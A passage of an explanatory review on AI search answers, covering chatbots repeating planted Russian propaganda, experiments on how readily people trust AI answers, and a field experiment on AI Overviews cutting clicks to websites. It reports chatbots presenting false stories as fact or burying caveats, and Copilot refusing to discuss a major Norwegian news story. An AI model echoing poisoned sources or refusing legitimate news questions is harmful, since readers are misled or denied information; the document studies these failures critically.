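The low figures leave out answers that only confuse the reader. In the working paper, 16% of answers would have left people unable to tell whether the story was true. Nearly a fifth of the chatbot answers in NPR's test were similarly muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

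AI summaries on search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links, although they debunked most of the stories. Google's AI Overviews were right most of the time, Bing's summaries failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed an overview for 27 of the 30 questions. A year earlier, the EBU had left AI Overviews out of its study because Google often didn't show them for news, including for most of the EBU's own 30 questions. Google may now show overviews for such questions more often, though the EBU's members were mostly in Europe and the two studies used different questions.

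Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. That rarity makes the results a poor guide to Google's overall error rate, but the questions were suitable for testing what happens when somebody asks about a false story, which is what NPR wanted to know.

### What companies do about planted claims

Blocking known propaganda sites is the most obvious defence. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, according to The Decoder, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot citing Pravda sites that April, so either the block was incomplete or the network had moved to new addresses, which Sadeghi says it adds continually. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited the network but repeated the same stories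 from other Russian sites.

Assistants also still use better-known Russian outlets. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported this in July, and Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported a finding by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders in September. Assistants sometimes cite an outlet without presenting its claims as fact. Of the 30 answers in the 2025 study that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a falsehood, two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. The rest presented the claim as one side of conflicting reports, which makes an invented story seem more credible than it is.

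Developers can also remove propaganda from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and other known sources of disinformation, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. An assistant built on such a model could still find a planted page through web search.

Chatbots used to avoid some false answers by declining to respond. NewsGuard's figures, which the EBU quotes, show that they declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after companies had added web search. Over the same year, the rate of false answers nearly doubled. In the EBU's own study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Refusals can also hide real news. Copilot would not discuss the case of a Norwegian doctor accused of abusing patients, which was one of the country's biggest stories of the year.

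After NPR showed Microsoft the questions Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google had responded similarly over the liver tests, with the same drawback.

Teaching models to examine their sources should work on a wider range of questions. When NPR asked about the Taiwanese petition in English, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that users can prompt this by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, and that the second answer is usually better.

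Reliable pages can also fill the gap in coverage that a planted claim depends on. Abu-Fadel reports that the models in Wack's research rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already well known, many of which newspapers will also have covered, so the fact-checks may not explain all of that difference. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies could work with news organizations to fill such gaps in advance and show a warning when a question has few good sources.

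## Why people trust AI answers

Whether people check an AI answer depends partly on how much they already trust it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured this trust by showing people the same text from Google with different labels, links and warnings.

### One text, six presentations

Li and Aral recruited 4,927 American adults through Prolific in March and April 2024. The sample roughly matched the population in gender and ethnicity, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would raise or lower crime, how often adults need vaccines, and how governments fight inflation. The text came from the Search Generative Experience, Google's test version of AI Overviews.

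Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings to get a trust score. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with a friend.

Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800. One group saw plain text without links and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out like a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI version with one addition: links, coloured highlighting, other users' ratings, or an explanation of how the system works. In three of these four groups, the researchers also varied the addition from one question to the next.

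| What participants saw | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labelled as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link | Only valid links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Coloured highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlights only | Orange and green highlights | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Other users' ratings | Plain AI answer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
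| Low ratings | High ratings | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| An explanation of the system | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |

All of these effects are small on a seven-point scale. Moving one of the five ratings by one step changes a participant's trust score by 0.2. The AI label therefore lowered average trust by about as much as if one participant in five had rated one statement one step lower.

The evidence for even this small effect is weak. The main calculation treats the nine ratings from each participant as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times, and chance alone produced a difference at least this large about 27% of the time. The effect on sharing passed the same check, so people are probably slightly less willing to share an answer when they think AI wrote it.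 However, the layout changed along with the label, and the experiment took place before the answers about rocks and glue became famous in May 2024.

### Links, colours and ratings

Links raised trust by 0.09 points. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no measurable difference to trust. Few participants can have noticed, because the group with links made only 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without them. Even if every extra click was on a link, participants opened about one link for every three answers. The experiment therefore shows that people trust links they have not opened, but not whether they would trust links they knew were bad.

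Google's answer to the inflation question included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Readers could have spotted the mistake from the title alone. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly increased trust.

The coloured highlighting imitated a feature of Google's chatbot. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral chose the passages by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that other pages contradicted.

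They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low. But no participant saw green by itself, because the two versions were orange alone and orange with green. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, their separate effects follow from the figures in the table:

effect of both colours = −0.157 + (0.338 ÷ 2) ≈ +0.01

effect of orange alone = −0.157 − (0.338 ÷ 2) ≈ −0.33

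Orange alone reduced trust by a third of a point, while orange with green hardly changed it, so adding green seems to have restored the lost trust. People reacted sensibly to the warnings, and there is no sign in these numbers that marking a claim as well supported makes readers suspicious.

Other users' ratings appeared as a sentence such as "80% of users found this helpful". The researchers drew the percentage at random, without regard to the answer, from 65 to 95 for high ratings and from 5 to 35 for low ones. By the same calculation, high ratings raised trust by about 0.12 points compared with no rating, and low ratings reduced it by about 0.09.

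The explanation used Google's description of the system, in which Google said that support from high-quality web results reduces hallucination, but the system can still misread its sources or give a biased picture. The explanation had no effect on average, but people without a college degree and people who had never used generative AI became more willing to share the answers after reading it.

### Who trusts AI answers more

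People with college degrees, people who had worked in technology, and frequent users of AI trusted AI answers more than other people did, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. Links had a bigger effect on people without degrees, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. One possible reason is that people who know little about AI have to judge an answer by whether it looks well sourced, but the experiment did not test this.

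Li and Aral also found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, and suggested that these people may have examined it less critically. Participants typically spent around 50 seconds on a page, and about one second less for each additional point of trust. Trust explained only 0.1% of the variation in time, so the result is very weak evidence about how carefully people read.

### Too little trust and too much

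People can trust AI answers too little on average and still believe most of the wrong ones. Suppose 91 of 100 answers are correct, as in Oumi's February test, and a reader believes 80 of them but cannot tell which answers are correct. This reader would reject about 18 correct answers and believe about seven of the nine wrong ones.

Being more sceptical of every answer is a poor remedy. If the reader believes only 70 answers, they accept six wrong ones instead of seven, but reject 27 correct ones instead of 18. A way to tell which nine answers are wrong would help the reader much more.

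Li and Aral's trust scores can't show whether people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the experiment did not compare trust in the two. A small change in average trust could come from people doubting correct claims, incorrect claims, or all claims equally.

### What people report in surveys

In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of American adults said they see AI summaries at least sometimes, including 45% who see them often or extremely often. Another 13% were not sure how often they see them.

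*A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 60% of respondents said they ever read the summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. The share who read them was 72% among adults under 30 and lowest among those aged 65 and over. Some of those who said no or were unsure have probably read an AI Overview without realizing it, because it appears in much the same place as a featured snippet.

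People who read an AI summary may also check it. When Morning Consult (2025) asked American adults about their typical search, 10% said they always used only the AI summary, 18% usually used it but sometimes scrolled further, and 31% used the summary and the ordinary results equally often. More than a quarter relied mainly on the summary. The share who check may be lower than these answers suggest, since people can scroll down for other reasons, and browsing records show that they rarely open the links in an overview.

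These figures don't show whether people know how an AI summary is made. Someone may recognize the label "AI Overview" and still assume that Google copied the text from a website or that an editor approved it.

### Choosing a car with an AI search tool

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when an AI answer is wrong. In spring 2023, the Microsoft researchers recruited 90 Americans to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery firm. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing. The others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered directly but did not search the web or give sources.

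Participants took 1.6 minutes per decision with the AI tool, compared with 3.4 minutes with the search engine. On the first four tasks they were about as accurate with either, making the correct decision 95% of the time with the AI tool and 92% with search. They rated the experience of using the AI tool 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search engine.

The researchers designed the fifth task to draw a wrong answer from the tool. It included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down. Only 47% of people using the AI tool chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of those using search.

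The 47% is the share of participants who received a correct answer from the tool. Of the 51 people who used it, the 24 who got a correct answer chose correctly, and the 27 who got a wrong answer chose wrongly. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to question it. Most of those misled after a single query had pasted in the researchers' question, while all 11 people who submitted four or more queries got accurate answers. So participants could have avoided the error, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to look for it. They rated the tool as reliable as the other group rated search.

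Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, and they had no links, which a present-day AI Overview would have given them. The 47% is also a poor estimate of how often AI search misleads shoppers, because the researchers picked a car that the model got wrong. The study is useful for showing how readily people accepted the error.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

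In the first of three experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same page. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it only about half the time. If it had no effect when they did not consult it, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

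Participants who consulted the assistant followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given those wrong answers anyway. But the gap of only 13 points means participants were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

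"Surrender" is a strong word for this. The experiment recorded people's answers, which are only indirect evidence of how much they thought. Participants did not know that the researchers had made the assistant fail half the time, and following a tool that is usually right can be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI is not always irrational. Their broader theory treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) says this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two, but an experiment with seven puzzles and a chatbot on the same page can't establish that.

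In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92% versus 88%). They therefore followed correct advice about 35 points more often than wrong advice, compared with about 8 points in the control group. General distrust can't produce that improvement. Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so we can't tell which mattered more. The feedback may have helped by showing people that the assistant made mistakes, and Google's users seldom get such feedback.

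### When people stop saying "I don't know"

AI Overviews appear without a request, unlike the assistant in these puzzles. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested both unrequested and requested AI answers. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

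When participants had to request the AI's advice, having it available cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 32% to 2%. In a later experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 when people could consult the AI, but the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. Participants who gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining said "I don't know" to 7% of the questions with automatic advice, compared with 39% without it. They also answered more accurately than people who saw the same advice with no money at stake.

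Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool when they gave fewer "I don't know" responses, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and someone who can't remember a uniform has a decent reason to repeat a definite answer from a source that is normally right. The experiments show that a fluent wrong answer can lead people to make a confident mistake when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered all but the hardest questions correctly.

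How much people rely on AI answers also depends on what they are looking for. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, added AI summaries to a search engine for social science and observed 30 users. They rarely expanded the summaries and clicked only slightly fewer results. These users were looking for studies and datasets, which a summary can't replace. By contrast, someone who wants to know the length of a car can stop reading once they see a number.

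### Proposed changes to the design

Aral and colleagues recommend that every substantial claim in an AI answer link to the passage that supports it. They also want highlighting that shows how confident the system is, and badges on claims on which reputable sources disagree.

A link to the exact passage would save the reader from searching a long article for one sentence. It might have exposed the mistake about inflation. But Li and Aral's results suggest that such links would also increase trust among readers who never open them. If a company added more links without improving the match between claims and sources, people would trust the answers more with no better reason. The links would probably help most if the company's software checked each passage before showing the answer and removed unsupported claims. Even that would not catch omissions such as those in the liver-test answer.

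Better evidence supports confidence signals. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured measurements in the AI tool's answers red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and green if the probability was higher. On the task where the model tended to err, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Participants rated the tool as slightly less reliable with highlighting, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

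Participants who saw warnings took some extra time because many of them asked further questions, although Aral and colleagues cite this research as evidence that such signals reduce overreliance without sacrificing speed. The extra time is reasonable for checking a doubtful number, and people spent it mostly when they needed to. Among those with highlighting who began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an easy task and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one.

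However, the signal was unusually good. The model's low confidence coincided with its errors because the researchers had given it the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities do not always match the chance of being correct, and that training on human preferences can make the match worse. A model can also be confident in a false claim because its source states it confidently, as with the satirical article about eating rocks. Even with the warnings, more than 40% of participants chose the wrong vehicle.

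Orange highlights led Li and Aral's participants to trust the answers less and spend about five seconds less on each page than people who saw no highlighting. The participants had no links to open and could not ask another question. A warning is probably much more useful when the reader can act on it immediately, for example by opening the two pages that disagree.

Their orange highlights are also the closest test of a badge for contested claims, since the researchers put them on claims that other pages contradicted. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the experiment can't show whether they doubted only the contested claim or the rest of the answer too. A badge that stated the disagreement would be more informative than a colour. For Bob Marley's museum, it could have shown that sources gave both 1986 and 1987. Such badges need not clutter the page, because Xu and colleagues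 found that the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4% of claims, which would mean a badge on fewer than one overview in five.

Showing AI answers only on request would respect people who don't want them, but it might do little to reduce overreliance. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who had to ask for advice did so for about five of the six questions. Participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" whether or not they had to ask. People who can also see ordinary search results might ask less often than people stuck on a film question.

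### Whether understanding the system would help

Most people use ordinary search without knowing how Google ranks pages. In the car experiment, 93% of the people using search chose correctly on the hard task, though their instructions didn't explain ranking. Many had found pages that compared vehicles side by side. A list of results lets people use what they already know, for example that a carmaker should know the size of its own cars, or that a shop wants to sell them something.

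An AI answer gives readers fewer chances to judge the sources, because the same confident prose may combine a manufacturer's page, a forum post and a guess by the model. Li and Aral ran the most direct test of whether it helps people to know that a language model produces likely words and can go beyond its sources. Their explanation did not change average trust. This result is only mildly discouraging, because the text mixed reassurance with warnings. A good explanation might also help people doubt unreliable answers while leaving average trust unchanged, and that benefit would not be visible in the trust score.

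General knowledge about language models probably does little to help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because knowing that any sentence might be a hallucination doesn't show which ones are. People who had worked in technology were less swayed by links, which suggests that some kinds of knowledge are useful. But they also trusted AI answers more overall, and they differ from others in many ways besides their understanding of AI.

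Advice about particular failures seems more promising. People could learn to ask for each measurement separately, open the link before acting on a number, and check who a medical range applies to. They wouldn't need to know how a model chooses its next word. Researchers could test this advice by giving it to one group and Google's explanation to another, then comparing how often each group accepted correct and incorrect answers.

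## A field experiment that removed AI Overviews

Li and Aral's participants rarely opened the links in an AI answer, but they were reading text that researchers had picked for them. Agarwal and Sen studied people's own searches. For two weeks in early 2026, they hid AI Overviews from some people, left them in place for others, and compared how often each group went from a search to a website.

### How the experiment worked

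Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans on Prolific who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Participants installed an extension that recorded their searches, what Google showed them and what they clicked. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 took part. Most of the others failed an eligibility check, for example because they had visited Google fewer than ten times in the previous 20 days. The researchers also excluded 19 people whose job was to rate Google's search results.

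Software put each participant into one of three groups at random:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For 295 people, the extension sent every search to AI Mode.

In the first two groups, more than 95% of people later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) recalls Sen saying that only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews. Participants therefore probably did not change their behaviour to please the researchers.

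The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview to someone in the second group, so the researchers could compare the same type of search with and without an overview.

Agarwal and Sen registered the main measures for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) the day before the experiment began, which made it harder to choose measures afterward for their striking results. They recruited fewer than the 1,500 or so participants they had planned for, but they calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. The shortfall therefore matters mainly for comparisons between smaller groups, such as older and younger users.

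### The effect on clicks

The table covers searches for which Google chose to show an overview. It counts clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, known as organic clicks.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without a click, April draft | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, June revision | 73% | 54% |

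*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its latest revision, from June, that overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. The April draft gave 38% and 33%. The 34.5% is a relative increase, equivalent to about 19 more searches in every hundred ending without a visit to a website.

Clicks on ads did not measurably change. In the April draft, people clicked about two ads for every hundred of these searches, whether or not they saw the overview. With so few ad clicks, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

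Overviews appeared on only about two-fifths of searches, so they reduced the visitors Google sends to websites by less than 40% overall. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.64 clicks per search with overviews hidden and 0.52 with ordinary Google, a loss of 19%. Part of that gap comes from searches that had no overview in either group, where the small difference was probably chance. The totals for each person avoid this problem. Over two weeks, the average user of ordinary Google made about 51 organic clicks, and hiding the overviews added 7.6 clicks on the searches that would have had them. By that measure, the overall loss was about 13%.

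More than 80% of overviews appeared at the very top of the page. These cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while overviews lower on the page made no difference. The first organic result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Moving every overview down the page might therefore restore many visits, but the experiment can't confirm this because Google chose where to put each overview, and the lower ones may have appeared on different types of searches.

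PPC Land reports a loss of 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information. The researchers found no clear effect on searches meant to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had fewer of these to study.

### What earlier comparisons could not settle

In Pew's panel data from March 2025, people also clicked less often when an overview appeared. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. When an overview appeared, they clicked a source cited in it on only about 1% of visits. Pew first published this comparison in 2025, and the 2026 paper by Chapekis and colleagues analyses the same 900 people, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

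This comparison can't establish cause because Google chooses which searches get an overview. Someone who types "height of Ben Nevis" may get an overview and needs only one number, while someone who types "BBC News" wants to visit a website and will click through to it whatever else is on the page. The first search would probably bring fewer clicks even if overviews had no effect.

Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, and still found that the odds of a click were about half as high when an overview appeared. But they could not control for everything that leads Google to show an overview, and they acknowledge that they can't establish causation from their data.

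Comparisons over time can confuse the effect of overviews with the effect of other changes. PPC Land cites the marketing firm Seer Interactive, which found that click rates on searches with overviews fell by 61% for organic results and 68% for ads between June 2024 and September 2025. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on ad clicks, so much of the decline Seer measured may have had another cause, such as a change in which searches brought up overviews.

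Random assignment avoids both problems. The two groups searched during the same weeks and were alike on average, except that one saw overviews. The extension changed nothing on searches that didn't trigger an overview, so these served as a check, and the two groups clicked about equally often on them (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search).

The experiment also shows that a simple comparison would have been only slightly off. Among people using ordinary Google, searches with an overview brought 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, while the experimental estimate in the same draft was 38%. Google's choice of which searches get an overview therefore made little difference to the comparison, at least in this sample. Despite Google's objections, Pew's gap of 47% was probably a fair guide to the size of the effect, but it took an experiment to show that.

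The two studies differ greatly in how often people clicked. On pages without an overview, half of the searches by ordinary Google users in the experiment led to a website, compared with 15% of visits in Pew's data. Pew counted only a person's next action after each visit to a results page. It also missed clicks on links absent from the results pages its researchers collected later.

### Google's claim of better clicks

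Google has argued that overviews send websites better visitors. Liz Reid, who leads Google Search, described "higher-quality clicks", meaning that visitors stay longer and are more likely to buy something. Radsch notes that Reid also said the total number of clicks was stable, and that Google published no data to support either statement.

In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested the quality claim. They measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. If overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, the remaining visits should have looked better on average. None of the three measures differed between the groups.

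This is good evidence against the idea that websites lost only worthless clicks. But in Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers acknowledged they couldn't see whether visitors bought anything. They also had too few clicks from links inside the overviews to study those visitors separately. Google has far more data and may be measuring something else.

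Even so, the improvement would have to be very large to make up for the loss. If a website gets 39.8% fewer visits, each remaining visit must be worth 66% more for its income to stay the same:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.398) ≈ 1.66

### Google's claim of more searches

Google also says overviews lead people to search more. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* reports that in July 2025 Pichai put the increase at more than 10% for the types of queries that show overviews. A large enough increase could bring websites more visitors even if each search brought fewer.

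Agarwal and Sen report no measurable change in the number of searches, but this is a weak test of Google's claim. People made about 98 searches in two weeks with overviews and 93 without them. The difference of five has a margin of error of about 17, so a 10% increase from overviews is quite possible. The experiment also began long after Google introduced overviews. If people had already learned to ask Google more questions, hiding the overviews for two weeks without telling them might not change that habit.

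If overviews raised the number of these searches by 10% but cut clicks per search by 39.8%, the searches would still produce about 34% fewer clicks in total.

Reid's statement that total clicks were stable could still be true. If overviews reduce Google's total organic clicks by 13%, as the per-person totals suggest, about 15% more searches of all kinds would restore the total. Those extra searches might have happened anyway as more people used Google. In that case, websites would get as many visits as before, but fewer than they would have got without overviews.

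The evidence on separate chatbots is more encouraging for websites. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied American browsing records from 2019 to 2024. After people started using chatbots, they visited more different websites, and for a short time they also searched more. But people chose when to start, and they may have done so because they had a demanding task that would have led them to more websites anyway. An overview is also more likely than a chatbot to replace a visit, because it appears when someone is already looking at a page of links.

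### Did people miss the overviews?

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they could find things. Both groups gave ratings of about 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference on any of the three questions.

This result is surprising because Google promotes the feature as a major improvement. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people read an overview when it appears at the top of the page but are just as happy with links when it doesn't. The overview may save them little effort if the first link answers the question.

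However, the survey could have missed small benefits. Saving ten seconds on a search is useful, but few people would remember it two weeks later. Participants also rated Google as a whole, and most of their searches had no overview. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people finished in about half the time with an AI tool and liked using it much more. Overviews may therefore help with some tasks even if they make little difference to people's overall opinion of Google.

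The survey also did not test whether people got correct answers. Overviews could have left people better or worse informed without changing their satisfaction, since few people realize when they have read something false. Radsch's claim that overviews give users "nothing" therefore goes further than the evidence.

### The AI Mode group

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. They also rated Google more than one point lower on overall satisfaction and on quality of information.

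These figures are less reliable because many more people dropped out of this group, either by uninstalling the extension or by getting around it. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the average participant may have disliked it more than the ratings suggest. Those who left may also have wanted links the most, which would exaggerate the fall in clicks. On the other hand, the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which inflates the number of clicks per search.

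The extension sent every search to AI Mode, including searches by people who just wanted to reach a familiar website, so the low ratings also don't mean that people who choose AI Mode dislike it. The result is better evidence against making AI Mode compulsory than against offering it.

### How far the results apply

All participants used desktop computers, so the experiment has no data on phones. Radsch expects a bigger effect on phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen. That is plausible, and a phone may also hide the cited sources until the reader taps "Show more".

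The participants were paid volunteers with an average age of about 38. In the April draft, overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among people comfortable with AI tools. The general population is older than this sample but may be less comfortable with AI, so the effect on the public could be larger or smaller. These group differences were only just statistically significant, and the public registration does not list comfort with AI among the planned comparisons.

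The main experiment lasted only two weeks. According to Seufert's interview, about 60% of participants kept the extension afterward, and the researchers then swapped the first two groups. Clicks again went up when the extension hid the overviews, so the result is unlikely to have come from an unusual group of people. But this doesn't show what happens over years, when people might learn to scroll past overviews or stop looking at links altogether.

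Google has also changed the product since February 2026. In May it made it easier to ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, which could further reduce visits to websites. In October it moved links higher in many answers, which could bring some visits back.

### Less checking by readers

A lost visit can hurt the reader, the website, both or neither. When an overview gives a correct football score, the reader loses nothing, but the sports site loses a chance to show an advertisement. A reader who believes the wrong range for a liver test may come to harm, while the hospital whose page they didn't open loses no advertising income because it sells no advertising.

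For readers, the important change is the 19 searches per hundred that would have led to a website but no longer do. A reader who doesn't open a page is less likely to notice who wrote it, how old it is, or what exceptions it mentions. However, most people were not comparing several sources before, so overviews mainly led people who would have read one page to read none. In the June figures, people who clicked at all made an average of about 1.35 clicks without an overview and 1.37 with one, which means well over half must have clicked only once.

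Very few people open the cited sources. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks, while Radsch gives 7%. Either figure means about three clicks per hundred searches with an overview. Pew's figure of 1% is lower partly because its researchers collected only the first three sources in each overview. Xu and colleagues found in their audit that overviews cited eight pages on average. If that was also true in this experiment, a cited page would get about one visit for every 300 times the overview appeared.

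A contradiction between an overview and its source can therefore go unnoticed by almost everyone who sees the overview. But readers who don't click on a source haven't always accepted the answer. They may have compared it with the text under the ordinary links, known the answer already, or ignored the overview. And someone who reads a correct overview instead of a bad website is better informed.

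### Less income for writers

Many websites rely on visitors who see advertisements, subscribe or come back later. Xu and colleagues found visible ads on 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews. The share was 60% for pages cited on sport and 28% for those on health, where many sites earn money in other ways. These figures are minimums, because they counted links to Facebook, YouTube and similar sites as having no ads. Without those links, the overall share is 59%.

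These percentages don't measure lost income. Almost 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of results, so they would probably have got few visitors from those searches anyway. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the top-ranked links lost the most traffic, whether or not the overview cited them.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, give a rough estimate of what a visit is worth in advertising:

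income per 1,000 visits = ad spaces per page × share filled × publisher's share of the price × price per 1,000 ads

A thousand visits bring a publisher about $9 to $31 in ad revenue, assuming 5.22 ad spaces per page, 75% to 90% of them filled, prices of $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads, and a 70% share for the publisher. A small website that loses 100,000 visits a month would therefore lose roughly $900 to $3,100 a month, plus any subscriptions those visitors would have bought.

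Some publishers report much heavier losses. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. In a trade survey of larger publishers, visits from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

The 10% is close to the overall effect in the experiment, though other changes may have contributed to it. The extreme cases are harder to explain by overviews alone. Even an overview at the top of the page cut clicks by an average of 47%. A site that specializes in questions an overview can answer completely might lose more, but a 90% fall suggests something else also changed, such as the site's ranking on Google.

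### Wikipedia's lost visitors

The best-known estimate for a single website, a 15% fall in traffic to English Wikipedia articles, comes from an earlier version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study. In the latest version, from October 2026, the estimate is about 5%.

Both versions rely on Google having introduced overviews in the United States before other countries. The researchers compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, before and after overviews arrived. If English traffic fell more, overviews may be the reason.

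The earlier version covered 52,262 English articles and their versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. After Google began testing overviews in March 2024, the average English article lost 242 views a day, while the average article in the other languages lost 21. The difference of 221 is 15% of the English average before the testing began.

This calculation exaggerates the effect, because English articles had almost ten times as many views to lose. In percentage terms, English traffic fell by 17% and traffic in the other languages by 14%. Comparing the percentages in the same data gives a much smaller relative fall:

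(1,216 ÷ 1,458) ÷ (133 ÷ 153) − 1 ≈ −4%

The latest version compares relative changes and counts only visits that came directly from search engines. It covers about half a million articles from December 2023 to December 2024. English search traffic fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

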